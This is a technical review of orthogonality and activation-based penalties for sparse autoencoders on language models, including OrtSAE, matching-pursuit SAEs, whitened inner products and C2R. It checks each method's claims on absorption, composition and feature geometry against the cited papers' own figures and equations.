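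The claim that the penalty adds little training time is based on this last version. A BatchTopK SAE took 325 minutes to train without the penalty. With the penalty on every fifth step, it took 361 minutes with 8 chunks and 340 with 64. The paper's timing table omits the version that computes the penalty on every step. If that version has five times the overhead, it would add about 180 minutes, or 55 per cent, with 8 chunks. The same table lists 373 minutes for a Matryoshka SAE, an overhead of 15 per cent, although elsewhere the paper gives that overhead as 50 per cent.

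### How separating directions can repair a latent

A penalty on decoder directions can reduce absorption, in which a latent fails to fire, by making that failure increase the reconstruction error. In Chanin and colleagues' model, the parent latent has decoder direction $\mathbf{u}$ and the child latent has $\mathbf{v} + \delta\mathbf{u}$, so the cosine between them is $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. If the penalty removes $\mathbf{u}$ from the child's direction and the parent latent still doesn't fire when both features occur, the SAE reconstructs $\mathbf{v}$ instead of $\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$, with a squared error of 1. Training reduces this error by changing the encoder so that the parent latent fires.

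In an SAE with an L1 term, the orthogonality penalty would reduce absorption but not eliminate it. Absorption lowers the rest of the loss by an amount proportional to $\delta$, while the penalty on the pair is roughly proportional to $\delta^2$ when $\delta$ is small. Near zero, the reduction grows faster than the penalty, so the total loss is lowest at some $\delta$ above zero. In OrtSAE, which has no L1 term, absorption lowers the loss only when the parent latent stops activating and another latent can take its place. To prevent absorption, the penalty must then outweigh the whole reduction. This is hardest for features that often occur together, because the reduction grows with their frequency and the penalty does not. Jin and colleagues object that OrtSAE addresses absorption only indirectly, through decoder geometry, although absorption is defined in terms of activations.

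An orthogonality penalty discourages an SAE from keeping overlapping latents for "red", "square" and "red square". The SAE can remove the overlap by dropping either the composite latent or the two simple ones. The reconstruction loss prevents the second outcome only if other combinations of colour and shape are common enough in the data.

For this reason, *MetaSAEs* (2026) proposes training a meta-SAE together with the main SAE and penalising decoder directions that the meta-SAE can rebuild from a few parts. The paper contrasts this with OrtSAE, which separates similar directions without regard to how they decompose. For the dictionary of nine colour-and-shape combinations, OrtSAE's penalty would be moderate, but the meta-SAE penalty would be high.

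### Results on Gemma and Llama

Korznikov and colleagues trained their main SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens of web text and L0 values from 25 to 130. The SAEs they compared saw the same data in the same order. They repeated the comparison at an L0 of 70 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Llama-3-8B:

| Network | SAE | Explained variance | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
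|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
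| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The penalty lowered explained variance by 0.007 on both networks, a relative increase in unexplained variance of about 4 per cent on Gemma and 3 per cent on Llama. The Matryoshka SAE increased unexplained variance by about 20 per cent on each network.

The Matryoshka SAE's disadvantage nearly disappears when measured by how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructed activations. On layer 12 at an L0 of 70, the prediction loss was 2.5312 with BatchTopK, 2.5319 with OrtSAE and 2.5321 with Matryoshka, compared with 2.4533 for the unaltered network. At an L0 of 40, the gap between OrtSAE and Matryoshka was wider, with losses of 2.5646 and 2.5786 respectively.

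The table shows that lower cosines between directions do not guarantee less absorption. On Gemma, OrtSAE has a lower mean cosine than the Matryoshka SAE, close to the 0.09 expected of random directions, but about six times as much absorption. The Matryoshka loss targets absorption itself by making it increase reconstruction error, which works much better in these results. The two methods are nearly equal on composition, which the meta-SAE measures from decoder directions alone.

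The abstract of Korznikov and colleagues' paper reports a 65 per cent reduction in absorption relative to traditional SAEs. This figure is for layer 12 at an L0 of 70, where the text reports a drop of 0.17. Together, the two figures imply that absorption fell from about 0.26 to 0.09. But the test of chunk numbers, on the same layer at the same L0, gives an absorption rate of 0.15 even with the fewest chunks. If that rate is right and the drop was 0.17, the reduction was about 53 per cent. The layer-20 results also imply reductions smaller than 65 per cent against BatchTopK, of 57 per cent on Gemma and 53 per cent on Llama, compared with 93 and 85 per cent for the Matryoshka SAE.

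The abstract reports a 15 per cent reduction in composition, but the layer-20 results in the table imply 31 per cent on both networks. The paper gives one value per method without a margin of error, so "about half" is a safer summary for absorption than any exact figure.

### Are the unique latents discoveries?

Korznikov and colleagues compared an OrtSAE with a BatchTopK SAE, both at an L0 of 70, and counted a latent as unique if its cosine similarity with every latent in the other dictionary was below 0.2. By this measure, 9 per cent of OrtSAE's latents (about 5,900) were unique, compared with 1.5 per cent of BatchTopK's. In the abstract, this result appears as 9 per cent more distinct features, but the figure is a share of OrtSAE's dictionary, not an increase over BatchTopK.

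There is some reason to take these latents seriously. A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the penalty could not make an ordinary latent unique with a slight push. It would have to turn the latent almost to a right angle from its counterpart, and the reconstruction loss would counteract this if the latent were useful.

A latent that rarely fires meets little such resistance, because reconstruction seldom affects it while the penalty acts on it at every step. It could therefore drift into an empty region of the space, where it would count as unique without representing anything, as a random direction would. Korznikov and colleagues use an auxiliary loss against dead latents but do not report how many remained, or how often the unique ones fire. The asymmetry between 9 and 1.5 per cent could also arise from how the directions are spaced. BatchTopK's directions are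 clustered, so a more evenly spread dictionary will have more directions far from all of them, whether or not those directions represent new concepts.

Two controls would help to show whether OrtSAE's unique latents capture new concepts. The first is a second BatchTopK SAE trained from another seed. Some of its latents would also lack a match, and their share would provide a baseline. The second is Leask and colleagues' test, which here would mean adding OrtSAE's unique latents to the BatchTopK SAE to see whether its reconstruction improves. OrtSAE's overall explained variance is not enough to answer the question, because the penalty could lower it and offset a gain from new concepts.

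In the paper's worked examples, OrtSAE decomposes BatchTopK latents rather than discovering new concepts. One BatchTopK latent fires only on the token "Queen", and its direction is approximately a combination of two OrtSAE directions, one for "Queen" and one for titles and royal concepts. A latent for "jaw" breaks down into "jaw", the mouth, and the token "aw". Such decompositions would be expected if the BatchTopK latents had absorbed the more general concepts. However, Korznikov and colleagues chose the examples from latents that an OrtSAE combination could match with a cosine above 0.95, and they do not say how many latents passed that filter. The parts also do not generally count as unique. If two orthogonal parts contribute equally, each has a cosine of about 0.7 with the original latent, far above the 0.2 cutoff.

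### Penalising every pair

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, returned to the idea of penalising all pairs. Their training loss is

$$\frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2} + \lambda \sum_{i<j} (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight of the orthogonality penalty. Their aim was to change one concept in a language model without disturbing others, and the sum over all pairs follows from that aim. Suppose someone increases latent $j$ by $\Delta$ and then reads each latent's strength by taking the dot product of the activation vector with its decoder direction. The reading for latent $k$ changes by $\Delta\,(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{w}_k)$. The total squared disturbance is $\Delta^2$ times the sum of the squared dot products, so many slight overlaps can do as much harm as one large overlap.

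The same sum detects duplicates poorly. Among random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/2,304, or about 0.0004. If every latent in a dictionary of 65,536 had an exact copy, this average would rise by only 3.5 per cent, while OrtSAE's measure, computed over the whole dictionary at once, would rise from below 0.01 to 1. If every pair instead had a cosine of 0.1, the all-pairs average would be 23 times the random level, even though no latent would have a close neighbour.

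Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an existing TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, placed after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, on mathematical word problems with $K = 20$ and $\lambda$ between 0 and $10^{-4}$. They then froze the decoder and fine-tuned the rest of the SAE together with the language model. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step of SAE training.

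This sampling includes a given pair of latents on about one step in 4,096. The paper's set-up suggests 4 examples on each of 4 GPUs. At that batch size, one pass through the data takes about 23,000 steps, so the penalty compares a given pair about six times. Miller and colleagues describe their method as enforcing orthogonality across the full dictionary, in contrast to OrtSAE, but OrtSAE compares a given pair about 500 times as often per step.

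Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ nonetheless steadily reduced the sum of squared dot products, calculated on samples of 1,024 active latents. Miller and colleagues tested whether the penalty harmed performance by measuring the language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and found no significant difference between settings. This is weaker evidence than an unchanged explained variance would be, because the language model had adapted to the SAE and could have learned to compensate for a worse reconstruction. Its accuracy therefore does not show how well the dictionary describes the original network.

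The penalty's clearest side effect was a drop in the number of active latents, to about two thirds of the unpenalised number at the strictest setting. Miller and colleagues suspect that this drop is inherent in strict orthogonality. Because they measured overlap only on active latents, some of the geometric improvement may have come from overlapping latents becoming inactive instead of moving apart.

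Their paper also restates a classical guarantee about sparse codes. If the largest absolute cosine in a dictionary is $\mu$, a code with at most $K$ active latents is the only one that sparse for its activation vector, provided that

$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

For $K = 20$, every cosine would have to be below 0.026, whereas even random directions have a nearest neighbour at about 0.09. At OrtSAE's L0 of 70, the limit would be 0.007. No penalty could achieve this, because the Welch bound implies that any 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.020. Practical SAEs may still have unique codes, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

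### Penalising encoder rows against decoder directions

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, penalise a different kind of overlap. Their hierarchical SAE has a top level of general latents, each with a small SAE of its own that runs only when the general latent is active. A "dog" latent, for example, could have lower-level latents for breeds. To discourage several top-level latents for the same concept, they add

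$$L_{\text{bi}} = \frac{\|W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}} - \text{diag}(W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}})\|_F}{m^2 - m}$$

where $m$ is the number of top-level latents and the numerator is the square root of the sum of squared off-diagonal entries. Each of these entries is the dot product of one latent's encoder row with another latent's decoder direction. If they were all zero, feeding the reconstruction back into the encoder would produce no interference, because one latent's contribution would not affect another's reading.

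This condition, called bi-orthogonality, allows two decoder directions to be similar as long as the encoder can tell them apart. As a result, the penalty fails to register absorption in Chanin and colleagues' model. With $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ orthogonal, the dot product of the parent's encoder row and the child's decoder direction is

$$(\mathbf{u} - \delta\mathbf{v}) \cdot (\mathbf{v} + \delta\mathbf{u}) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

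The child's encoder row $\mathbf{v}$ is also orthogonal to the parent's decoder direction $\mathbf{u}$, so the penalty is zero at every degree of absorption, while the cosine between the two decoder directions rises to 0.71.

The penalty does respond to the simple case of composition. With "red", "square" and "red square" in two dimensions, the encoder row for "red" would have to be orthogonal to the decoder directions for both "square" and "red square". Only a row of zeros is orthogonal to both, and a latent with that row could not detect anything.

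Muchane and colleagues hoped that the orthogonality penalty would encourage latents to represent separate concepts that combine freely, but they had no measure of this and are unsure whether it worked. They applied versions with and without the penalty to the vectors that Gemma-2-2B uses to score possible next tokens, inspected the resulting latents by eye, and concluded that the penalty was not necessary for interpretability or hierarchy. The full hierarchical SAE reconstructed better than a TopK SAE and showed less absorption, but these results cannot be credited to the penalty because the hierarchical SAE also had additional lower-level latents.

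The size of the term is another reason for doubt. With 16,384 top-level latents, vectors of length 1 and overlaps of 0.02, the level expected by chance, the formula gives about 0.000001, which the coefficient of 0.1 reduces to about 0.0000001. Unless the code scales the term differently, it should barely affect any latent that contributes to reconstruction.

Even so, Muchane and colleagues found one practical benefit. With the penalty, the share of top-level latents that did not fire in a million tokens fell well below 1 per cent. This was about as low as with the usual auxiliary loss against dead latents, so they left that loss out. Miller and colleagues observed the opposite. The form of the penalty may partly explain the difference. A penalty on decoder directions alone produces no gradient for an inactive latent's encoder row, so it cannot directly make the latent fire again. A penalty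 that includes the encoder can change that row even while the latent is inactive. But the training also differed. Muchane and colleagues trained from scratch on multilingual Wikipedia text, while Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SAE on mathematical problems, where many latents may have had little left to represent.

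## Are a network's features nearly orthogonal in the first place?

Till wanted to test the assumption behind orthogonality penalties, that the network's own features point in nearly orthogonal directions. If related features overlap in the network, a penalty makes the dictionary less accurate. Theoretical work often assumes near-orthogonality. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) states the usual hypothesis that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and that the absolute cosine between any two of them is at most a small number $\varepsilon$. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) sets $\varepsilon$ to 0, explicitly as a simplification.

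### How close to orthogonal can a dictionary be?

The Welch bound sets a minimum for the largest absolute cosine between any two of $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, when $m > d$.

To derive it, put the cosines between all pairs in an $m \times m$ matrix, including each direction's cosine of 1 with itself. The diagonal adds up to $m$, and so do the eigenvalues. At most $d$ eigenvalues are non-zero, because the directions lie in $d$ dimensions, and the squares of $d$ numbers that add up to $m$ come to at least $m^2/d$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, so

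$$\sum_{i,j} (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)^2 \geq \frac{m^2}{d}$$

Miller and colleagues state this as one of a family of bounds. Subtracting the $m$ diagonal entries and dividing by the remaining $m(m-1)$ gives a minimum for the average squared cosine. The largest cosine cannot be below the root of that average:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j| \geq \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

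For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions the result is 0.020, an angle of almost 89 degrees.

A set reaches the bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine and the directions cover the space evenly. *Low-Coherence Frames from Group Fourier Matrices* (2015) describes this as difficult and sometimes impossible to achieve. *Two are better than one* (2011) notes that no set of more than $d^2$ directions can reach the bound, but that limit is about 5.3 million here. Deliberate constructions come fairly close to the bound. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) uses an error-correcting code to build dictionaries in 2,048 dimensions whose largest cosine is about 0.04.

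Random directions do worse on this measure because some pairs are close by chance. Their typical nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.09, more than four times the bound, and the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.13. But their average squared cosine is within 4 per cent of the minimum.

Jin and colleagues measured a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.33 in BatchTopK SAEs. Lack of room cannot explain this much overlap, so it must come from SAE training or from the network. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the average overlap between SAE directions falls as the network's dimension grows, but random directions would show the same trend.

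### The case for near-orthogonality

Overlap makes features harder to read. Suppose 70 features are active at strength 1, and each has a cosine of ±0.02, with random sign, to the direction of one inactive feature. The activation vector's dot product with that direction is then typically about $\sqrt{70} \times 0.02 \approx 0.17$, which a threshold can filter out. With cosines of ±0.1 it would be about 0.84, almost as large as a real signal. Training should therefore push a network towards small overlaps, at least between features that occur independently.

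Miller and colleagues make a similar argument about interventions. In their model $K$ randomly chosen latents are active, with variance $\sigma^2$, and someone changes one latent by $\Delta$. Their upper limit on the resulting error in the network's output is proportional to

$$(m-1)\,\bar{\mu}\,(K\sigma^2 + \Delta^2)$$

where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average squared cosine. A penalty that lowers $\bar{\mu}$ improves the guarantee, but only up to a point. By the Welch bound, $(m-1)\bar{\mu}$ cannot fall below 27.4 for the dictionary above, and random directions already give 28.4.

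Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, define a dictionary's quasi-orthogonality as its largest absolute cosine. From the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about preserving distances in fewer dimensions, they derive a value that a suitable dictionary need not exceed:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{JL}} = \sqrt{\frac{20 \ln m}{d}}$$

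This loose limit is 0.31 for the dictionary above, about 15 times the Welch bound. They report that the decoders of published SAEs often exceed it, and conclude that those decoders can be highly unreliable. The conclusion does not follow from the lemma, which shows that a well-separated dictionary exists but not that the network uses one. The test is also very sensitive, since one duplicate pair among 2.1 billion is enough to fail it.

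Their other argument is that if the active directions are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem makes the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as long as the code $\mathbf{f}$. Overlap breaks this equality. For example, two latents at strength 1 with a cosine of 0.71 produce a squared length of 3.41 instead of 2. Lee and colleagues therefore add $(\|\mathbf{f}\|_2 - \|\mathbf{x}\|_2)^2$ to the loss and activate the strongest latents until the code is long enough, which removes the need to choose $K$. On GPT-2 small, this SAE reconstructed better than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on two of three layers. The gain depended on the weight of the new term, and other weights gave worse results than TopK. Even a perfect match in length would be weak evidence about the network's features, because positive and negative overlaps can cancel and latents that never fire together do not affect the length.

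### Related concepts may share a direction

The argument from interference is weaker for features that tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The autoencoder compresses each list into a short vector and reconstructs the entry for word $i$ as

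$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)\, f_j + b_i \Big)$$

The sum over other words is the interference. It would be noise if words occurred independently, but "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same text, so a positive dot product between their vectors lets each word help reconstruct the other. This overlap also permits smaller weights, so weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, encourages it.

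When the vector had 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. With 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months lay on a circle, which matches how often they occur together in the data. These overlaps are not a by-product of an SAE, because the autoencoder's inputs are the features themselves and their directions are known. The result may not carry over to a language model, which has to predict text instead of reconstructing a list of words.

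Evidence from trained dictionaries is more ambiguous. In a dictionary for the image model DINO, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) finds clusters and pairs of opposite directions instead of near-orthogonal ones. Absorption and composition could also produce clusters.

Orthogonality penalties could plausibly still suit "December" and "Christmas" if whatever they share, such as winter, is treated as a separate concept with its own latent, although this adds an active latent. This defence is less convincing for a circle of months, where the arrangement as a whole carries the information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which the geometry represents how concepts relate. In its example, the features of a hand game share one subspace, the features of a coin share another, and the two subspaces are orthogonal. A penalty on every similar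 pair would disturb the arrangement within each group as well as any accidental overlap between the groups.

### Features that need more than one direction

A circle of months is a feature manifold, a feature whose values fill a curved or multi-dimensional region instead of a line. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents, two along each axis in opposite directions, are enough to reconstruct every point, but the SAEs covered the circle with more latents, each firing on a shorter arc, which lowered the loss slightly.

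Tiling a circle with more latents reduces the sparsity penalty. Reconstructing a circle of radius 1 exactly takes activations with an average L1 norm of 1.27 with four latents, but at most 1.01 with 24 evenly spaced ones. Neighbouring directions among the 24 have a cosine of 0.97, so an orthogonality penalty would discourage this tiling. OrtSAE's penalty ignores opposite directions, so it would be zero for the four-latent solution.

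Neither solution is clearly better. With twelve tiles, each latent could stand for a month, whereas the four latents give coordinates that mean little individually, and any rotation of the axes would work equally well. But tiling takes more latents. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, a growing SAE uses most of its new latents on common manifolds instead of rarer features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

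SAEs may not tile manifolds much in practice, though Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. In the case they consider more realistic, the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, as they would if the feature varied in strength, and extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. They also examined public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, where nearest-neighbour cosines were well above the random level but seldom close to 1. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour above 0.97. In the one they checked, every such neighbour was dead, so these latents were not tiling a manifold. SAEs for the image model Inception v1 had many more close neighbours, which may be duplicates.

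### Orthogonal across levels but not within them

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes a weaker assumption, conditional orthogonality. Each concept has a level $\ell$ in a hierarchy, and the directions satisfy

$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever } \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

Park and colleagues found that parent and child concepts in language models tend to occupy orthogonal subspaces. On this view, the direction for "dog" would be orthogonal to whatever distinguishes a beagle from other dogs, but directions at the same level, such as "beagle" and "poodle", may overlap.

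The paper's matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) uses a different encoder instead of a penalty. An ordinary encoder computes all activations at once. MP-SAE starts with the whole activation vector as the residual $\mathbf{r}$, selects the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with it, and subtracts that latent's contribution:

$$\mathbf{r} \leftarrow \mathbf{r} - (\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

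It then repeats the step on what is left, called the residual. Suppose "beagle" is (1, 0), "poodle" is (0.6, 0.8) and the input is a beagle. A simple dot product gives "poodle" an activation of 0.6. MP-SAE selects "beagle" first, which leaves no residual, so "poodle" stays at 0. After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just selected. It is not guaranteed to be orthogonal to directions selected earlier, although in practice it was often nearly so.

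The paper tested the method on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the similarity between siblings but showed absorption. A Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but gave siblings negative cosines that were not in the data. MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity between siblings when siblings were weakly or moderately similar. Both deteriorated when siblings were highly similar, and eventually MP-SAE kept the levels separate but distorted the similarity between siblings.

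On real image models, MP-SAE's dictionary overlapped more overall than those of standard SAEs, but less among the latents active on any one input. Only active latents interfere with each other, so a low average cosine over the whole dictionary may be the wrong target. The result is weak evidence about the networks themselves, because MP-SAE's encoder subtracts each direction before choosing the next and so tends to avoid similar ones. The encoder also doesn't rule out composition. Given "red", "square" and "red square" latents and a red square as input, it picks "red square" first, with a dot product of 1.41 against 1 for the others, and then stops.

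### A different inner product

All these comparisons depend on the ordinary cosine. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that it has no special status. A language model scores possible next tokens by multiplying its final activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $W_U^{\top}$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $\mathbf{h}$ with $A\mathbf{h}$ and $W_U$ with $A^{-\top}W_U$ leaves every score unchanged but can change angles. For example, $A$ could keep (1, 0) in place and move (0, 1) to (1, 1), so a right angle becomes 45 degrees. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) likewise concludes that the overlap between features depends on the chosen metric. The argument is weaker for earlier layers, because language models repeatedly rescale activation vectors by their ordinary length, and most choices of $A$ would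 alter that step.

Their alternative is the atomic inner product. If the columns of $D$ are the network's true directions, which they call atoms, it is

$$\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v} \rangle_S = \mathbf{u}^{\top} S\, \mathbf{v}, \qquad S = (DD^{\top})^{-1}$$

Since $D$ is unknown, Hu and colleagues estimate $S$ as the inverse of the average of $\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}^{\top}$ over 100,000 activation vectors $\mathbf{k}$ per layer. Using this estimate is equivalent to whitening the activations (rescaling the space so that they have the same mean square in every direction) and then taking the ordinary dot product. The estimate matches the definition only if the atoms' strengths are uncorrelated and equally large on average. Atoms for "December" and "Christmas" would violate this condition because their strengths would be correlated.

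They tested the idea on activation vectors for 128 named entities in models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. The angles between these vectors centred well away from 90 degrees under the ordinary inner product and close to 90 degrees under the new one. But whitening produces this result almost automatically, whatever the features are. Two independent whitened vectors from the same sample have an average dot product of at most 1, while their squared lengths average $d$, so their cosine is usually near 0. They also compared whole activation vectors rather than features.

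Hu and colleagues then trained SAEs on entity activations and report that the learned directions are nearly orthogonal under the new inner product. Here too the average is a poor guide, because it can be low even if the dictionary is full of composites. If $S$ comes from the dictionary itself, the squared inner products over all pairs, including each direction with itself, sum to exactly $d$ for any dictionary that spans the space. If the rescaled directions also have equal lengths, their average squared cosine is the lowest that the Welch bound allows. Close neighbours are more informative, because exact duplicates have a cosine of 1 under every inner product. Hu and colleagues' "stability" score, 99.85 per cent for these SAEs, measures whether sparse codes are unique, not whether repeated trainings agree.

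If the claim is right, a penalty on ordinary cosine targets the wrong pairs. It would separate features that are orthogonal under $S$ but look similar because they share a direction in which all activations are large, and it could miss pairs that overlap only after whitening. Replacing the cosine in OrtSAE's penalty with its whitened version would be simple, since $S$ needs to be estimated only once per layer. Estimating $S$ from activations would also keep it from changing as the dictionary changes. When $S$ comes from the dictionary, adding "red square" to a dictionary of "red" and "square" changes the whitened cosine between "red" and "square" from 0 to −0.33, even though their directions stay the same.

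### What evidence would separate these views?

OrtSAE loses only a little explained variance, as it would if the network's features were nearly orthogonal. But this doesn't show that they are, because an SAE could achieve the same result with overlapping features by moving their shared parts into separate latents.

A better test would use directions found without an SAE. Researchers could take a labelled hierarchy, such as animals and breeds, estimate each concept's direction from the network's activations, and subtract the parent's direction from the child's. General near-orthogonality predicts cosines near the random level for all pairs. Conditional orthogonality allows siblings to overlap, but not parents and children. If Prieto and colleagues are right, overlap should increase with how often two concepts occur together, wherever they are in the hierarchy. Repeating the measurement after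 whitening would test the claim about inner products, provided that a control with shuffled labels shows how much of the change comes from whitening alone.

The word-list autoencoders allow a more direct test of the penalty because their true directions are known. Researchers could train SAEs on the compressed vectors with and without the penalty, then compare the learned directions with the true ones. If the penalty moves "December" and "Christmas" further apart than they are in the autoencoder, it is distorting the dictionary. For manifolds, researchers could check which inputs make similar latents fire. Tiles should respond to neighbouring values of one quantity, such as successive months, whereas duplicates should respond to the same inputs.

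## Can redundancy be reduced through activations instead of directions?

A penalty on decoder directions discourages all overlap, even though a network may store related features in overlapping directions. Absorption also shows in the activations, where a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept. Several methods therefore change when and how strongly latents fire, either by penalising the activations or by adding noise to the SAE's input.

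### Comparing activations across a batch

L1 and TopK apply to each input separately, so they don't penalise an SAE for representing a parent feature with one latent on some inputs and a different latent on others. Jin and colleagues consider this the root of both splitting and absorption. Their penalty, cross-sample consistency regularisation (C2R), therefore applies to a whole batch of inputs.

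Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations on every input in the batch, and $\|Z_i\|_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. For each latent, C2R finds the latent $j(i)$ with the most similar decoder direction. The penalty for a dictionary of $m$ latents is

$$L_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2 \big( \|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2 \big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions, or 0 if that cosine is negative.

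Suppose a parent concept is present at strength 1 in four samples, and the fourth also contains a child component of 0.5 at right angles to it. In a clean code, the parent latent's activations are (1, 1, 1, 1) and the child latent's are (0, 0, 0, 0.5). The L1 penalty is 4.5, and the penalty on the sum of batch norms is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Under full absorption, the parent latent's activations are (1, 1, 1, 0), and the child latent must reconstruct the whole fourth sample, with an activation of $\sqrt{1 + 0.25} \approx 1.12$. Absorption therefore lowers the L1 penalty from 4.5 to 4.12 but raises the batch-norm penalty from 2.5 to 1.73 + 1.12 = 2.85.

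The reversal occurs because silencing a latent on one of the many samples where it is active barely lowers the norm of its activations. Removing the fourth 1 lowers the parent's norm by only 0.27, while the child's norm rises by 0.62.

The formula has no term that penalises the joint activation of similar latents, although the paper's abstract describes it that way. Each norm depends on one latent alone, so the penalty doesn't depend on whether two latents fire on the same samples. In the example, latents fire together in the clean code but not in the absorbed code, yet the clean code has the lower penalty.

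### How far the guarantee reaches

Partial absorption complicates the result. If the child latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's signal on the fourth sample, the sum of norms is

$$\sqrt{3 + (1-\delta)^2} + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 0.25}$$

This sum is lowest at $\delta \approx 0.22$, not at 0. The last two columns of the following table add the cosine weight:

| Absorbed fraction | L1 cost | Sum of batch norms | Squared cosine | Weighted sum |
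|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 4.32 | 2.45 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 4.21 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 4.12 | 2.85 | 0.80 | 2.28 |

Without the weight, even half absorption costs almost the same as none. In general, let $A$ be the sum of the parent's squared activations on samples without the child, and $B$ the sum of the child's squared activations. The unweighted cost rises with $\delta$ only above

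$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

Here $A = 3$ and $B = 0.25$, so the formula gives 0.22. Jin and colleagues derive it correctly in their appendix, but Equation 13 in their main text puts the 1 inside the square root, which would give 0.28.

Equation 6 of the paper also gives the wrong direction for the child latent. It uses $(1-\alpha)L_1 + \alpha L_2$, scaled to length 1, where $L_1$ is the parent's direction, $L_2$ is the child's, and $\alpha$ is the absorbed fraction. At $\alpha = 0$ the child latent would point along the parent, although the text describes the two as orthogonal at that value. Swapping $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ fixes the end points but not the reconstruction, because at $\alpha = 1$ the child latent would have no child component left. The direction that preserves the reconstruction in the example is proportional to $\delta L_1 + 0.5L_2$. These errors affect the explanation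 but not the training, since the penalty does not use $\alpha$.

Jin and colleagues checked their condition on 4,555 pairs of absorbing and absorbed latents from trained SAEs, using 4 million tokens of text, and it held for 88.1 per cent of the pairs. If they tested the stricter version given in the main text, the correct version would hold at least as often. But the condition means only that a pair is above $\delta^*$, where the unweighted penalty reduces absorption rather than increasing it, as it does below $\delta^*$. The median ratio $A/B$ was about 82, so the unweighted penalty would typically stop reducing absorption at about 10 per cent.

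Training also computes the norms on one batch of 2,048 at a time. If a rare parent occurs only once in a batch, together with its child, then $A = 0$ and $\delta^* = 1$. The sum of norms then equals the L1 penalty and favours full absorption. Jin and colleagues compared absorption with frequency for the 26 first-letter features and found no sign that rarer features are absorbed more. However, they describe the SAE in this test as a BatchTopK SAE, so the test does not show how well C2R protects rare features.

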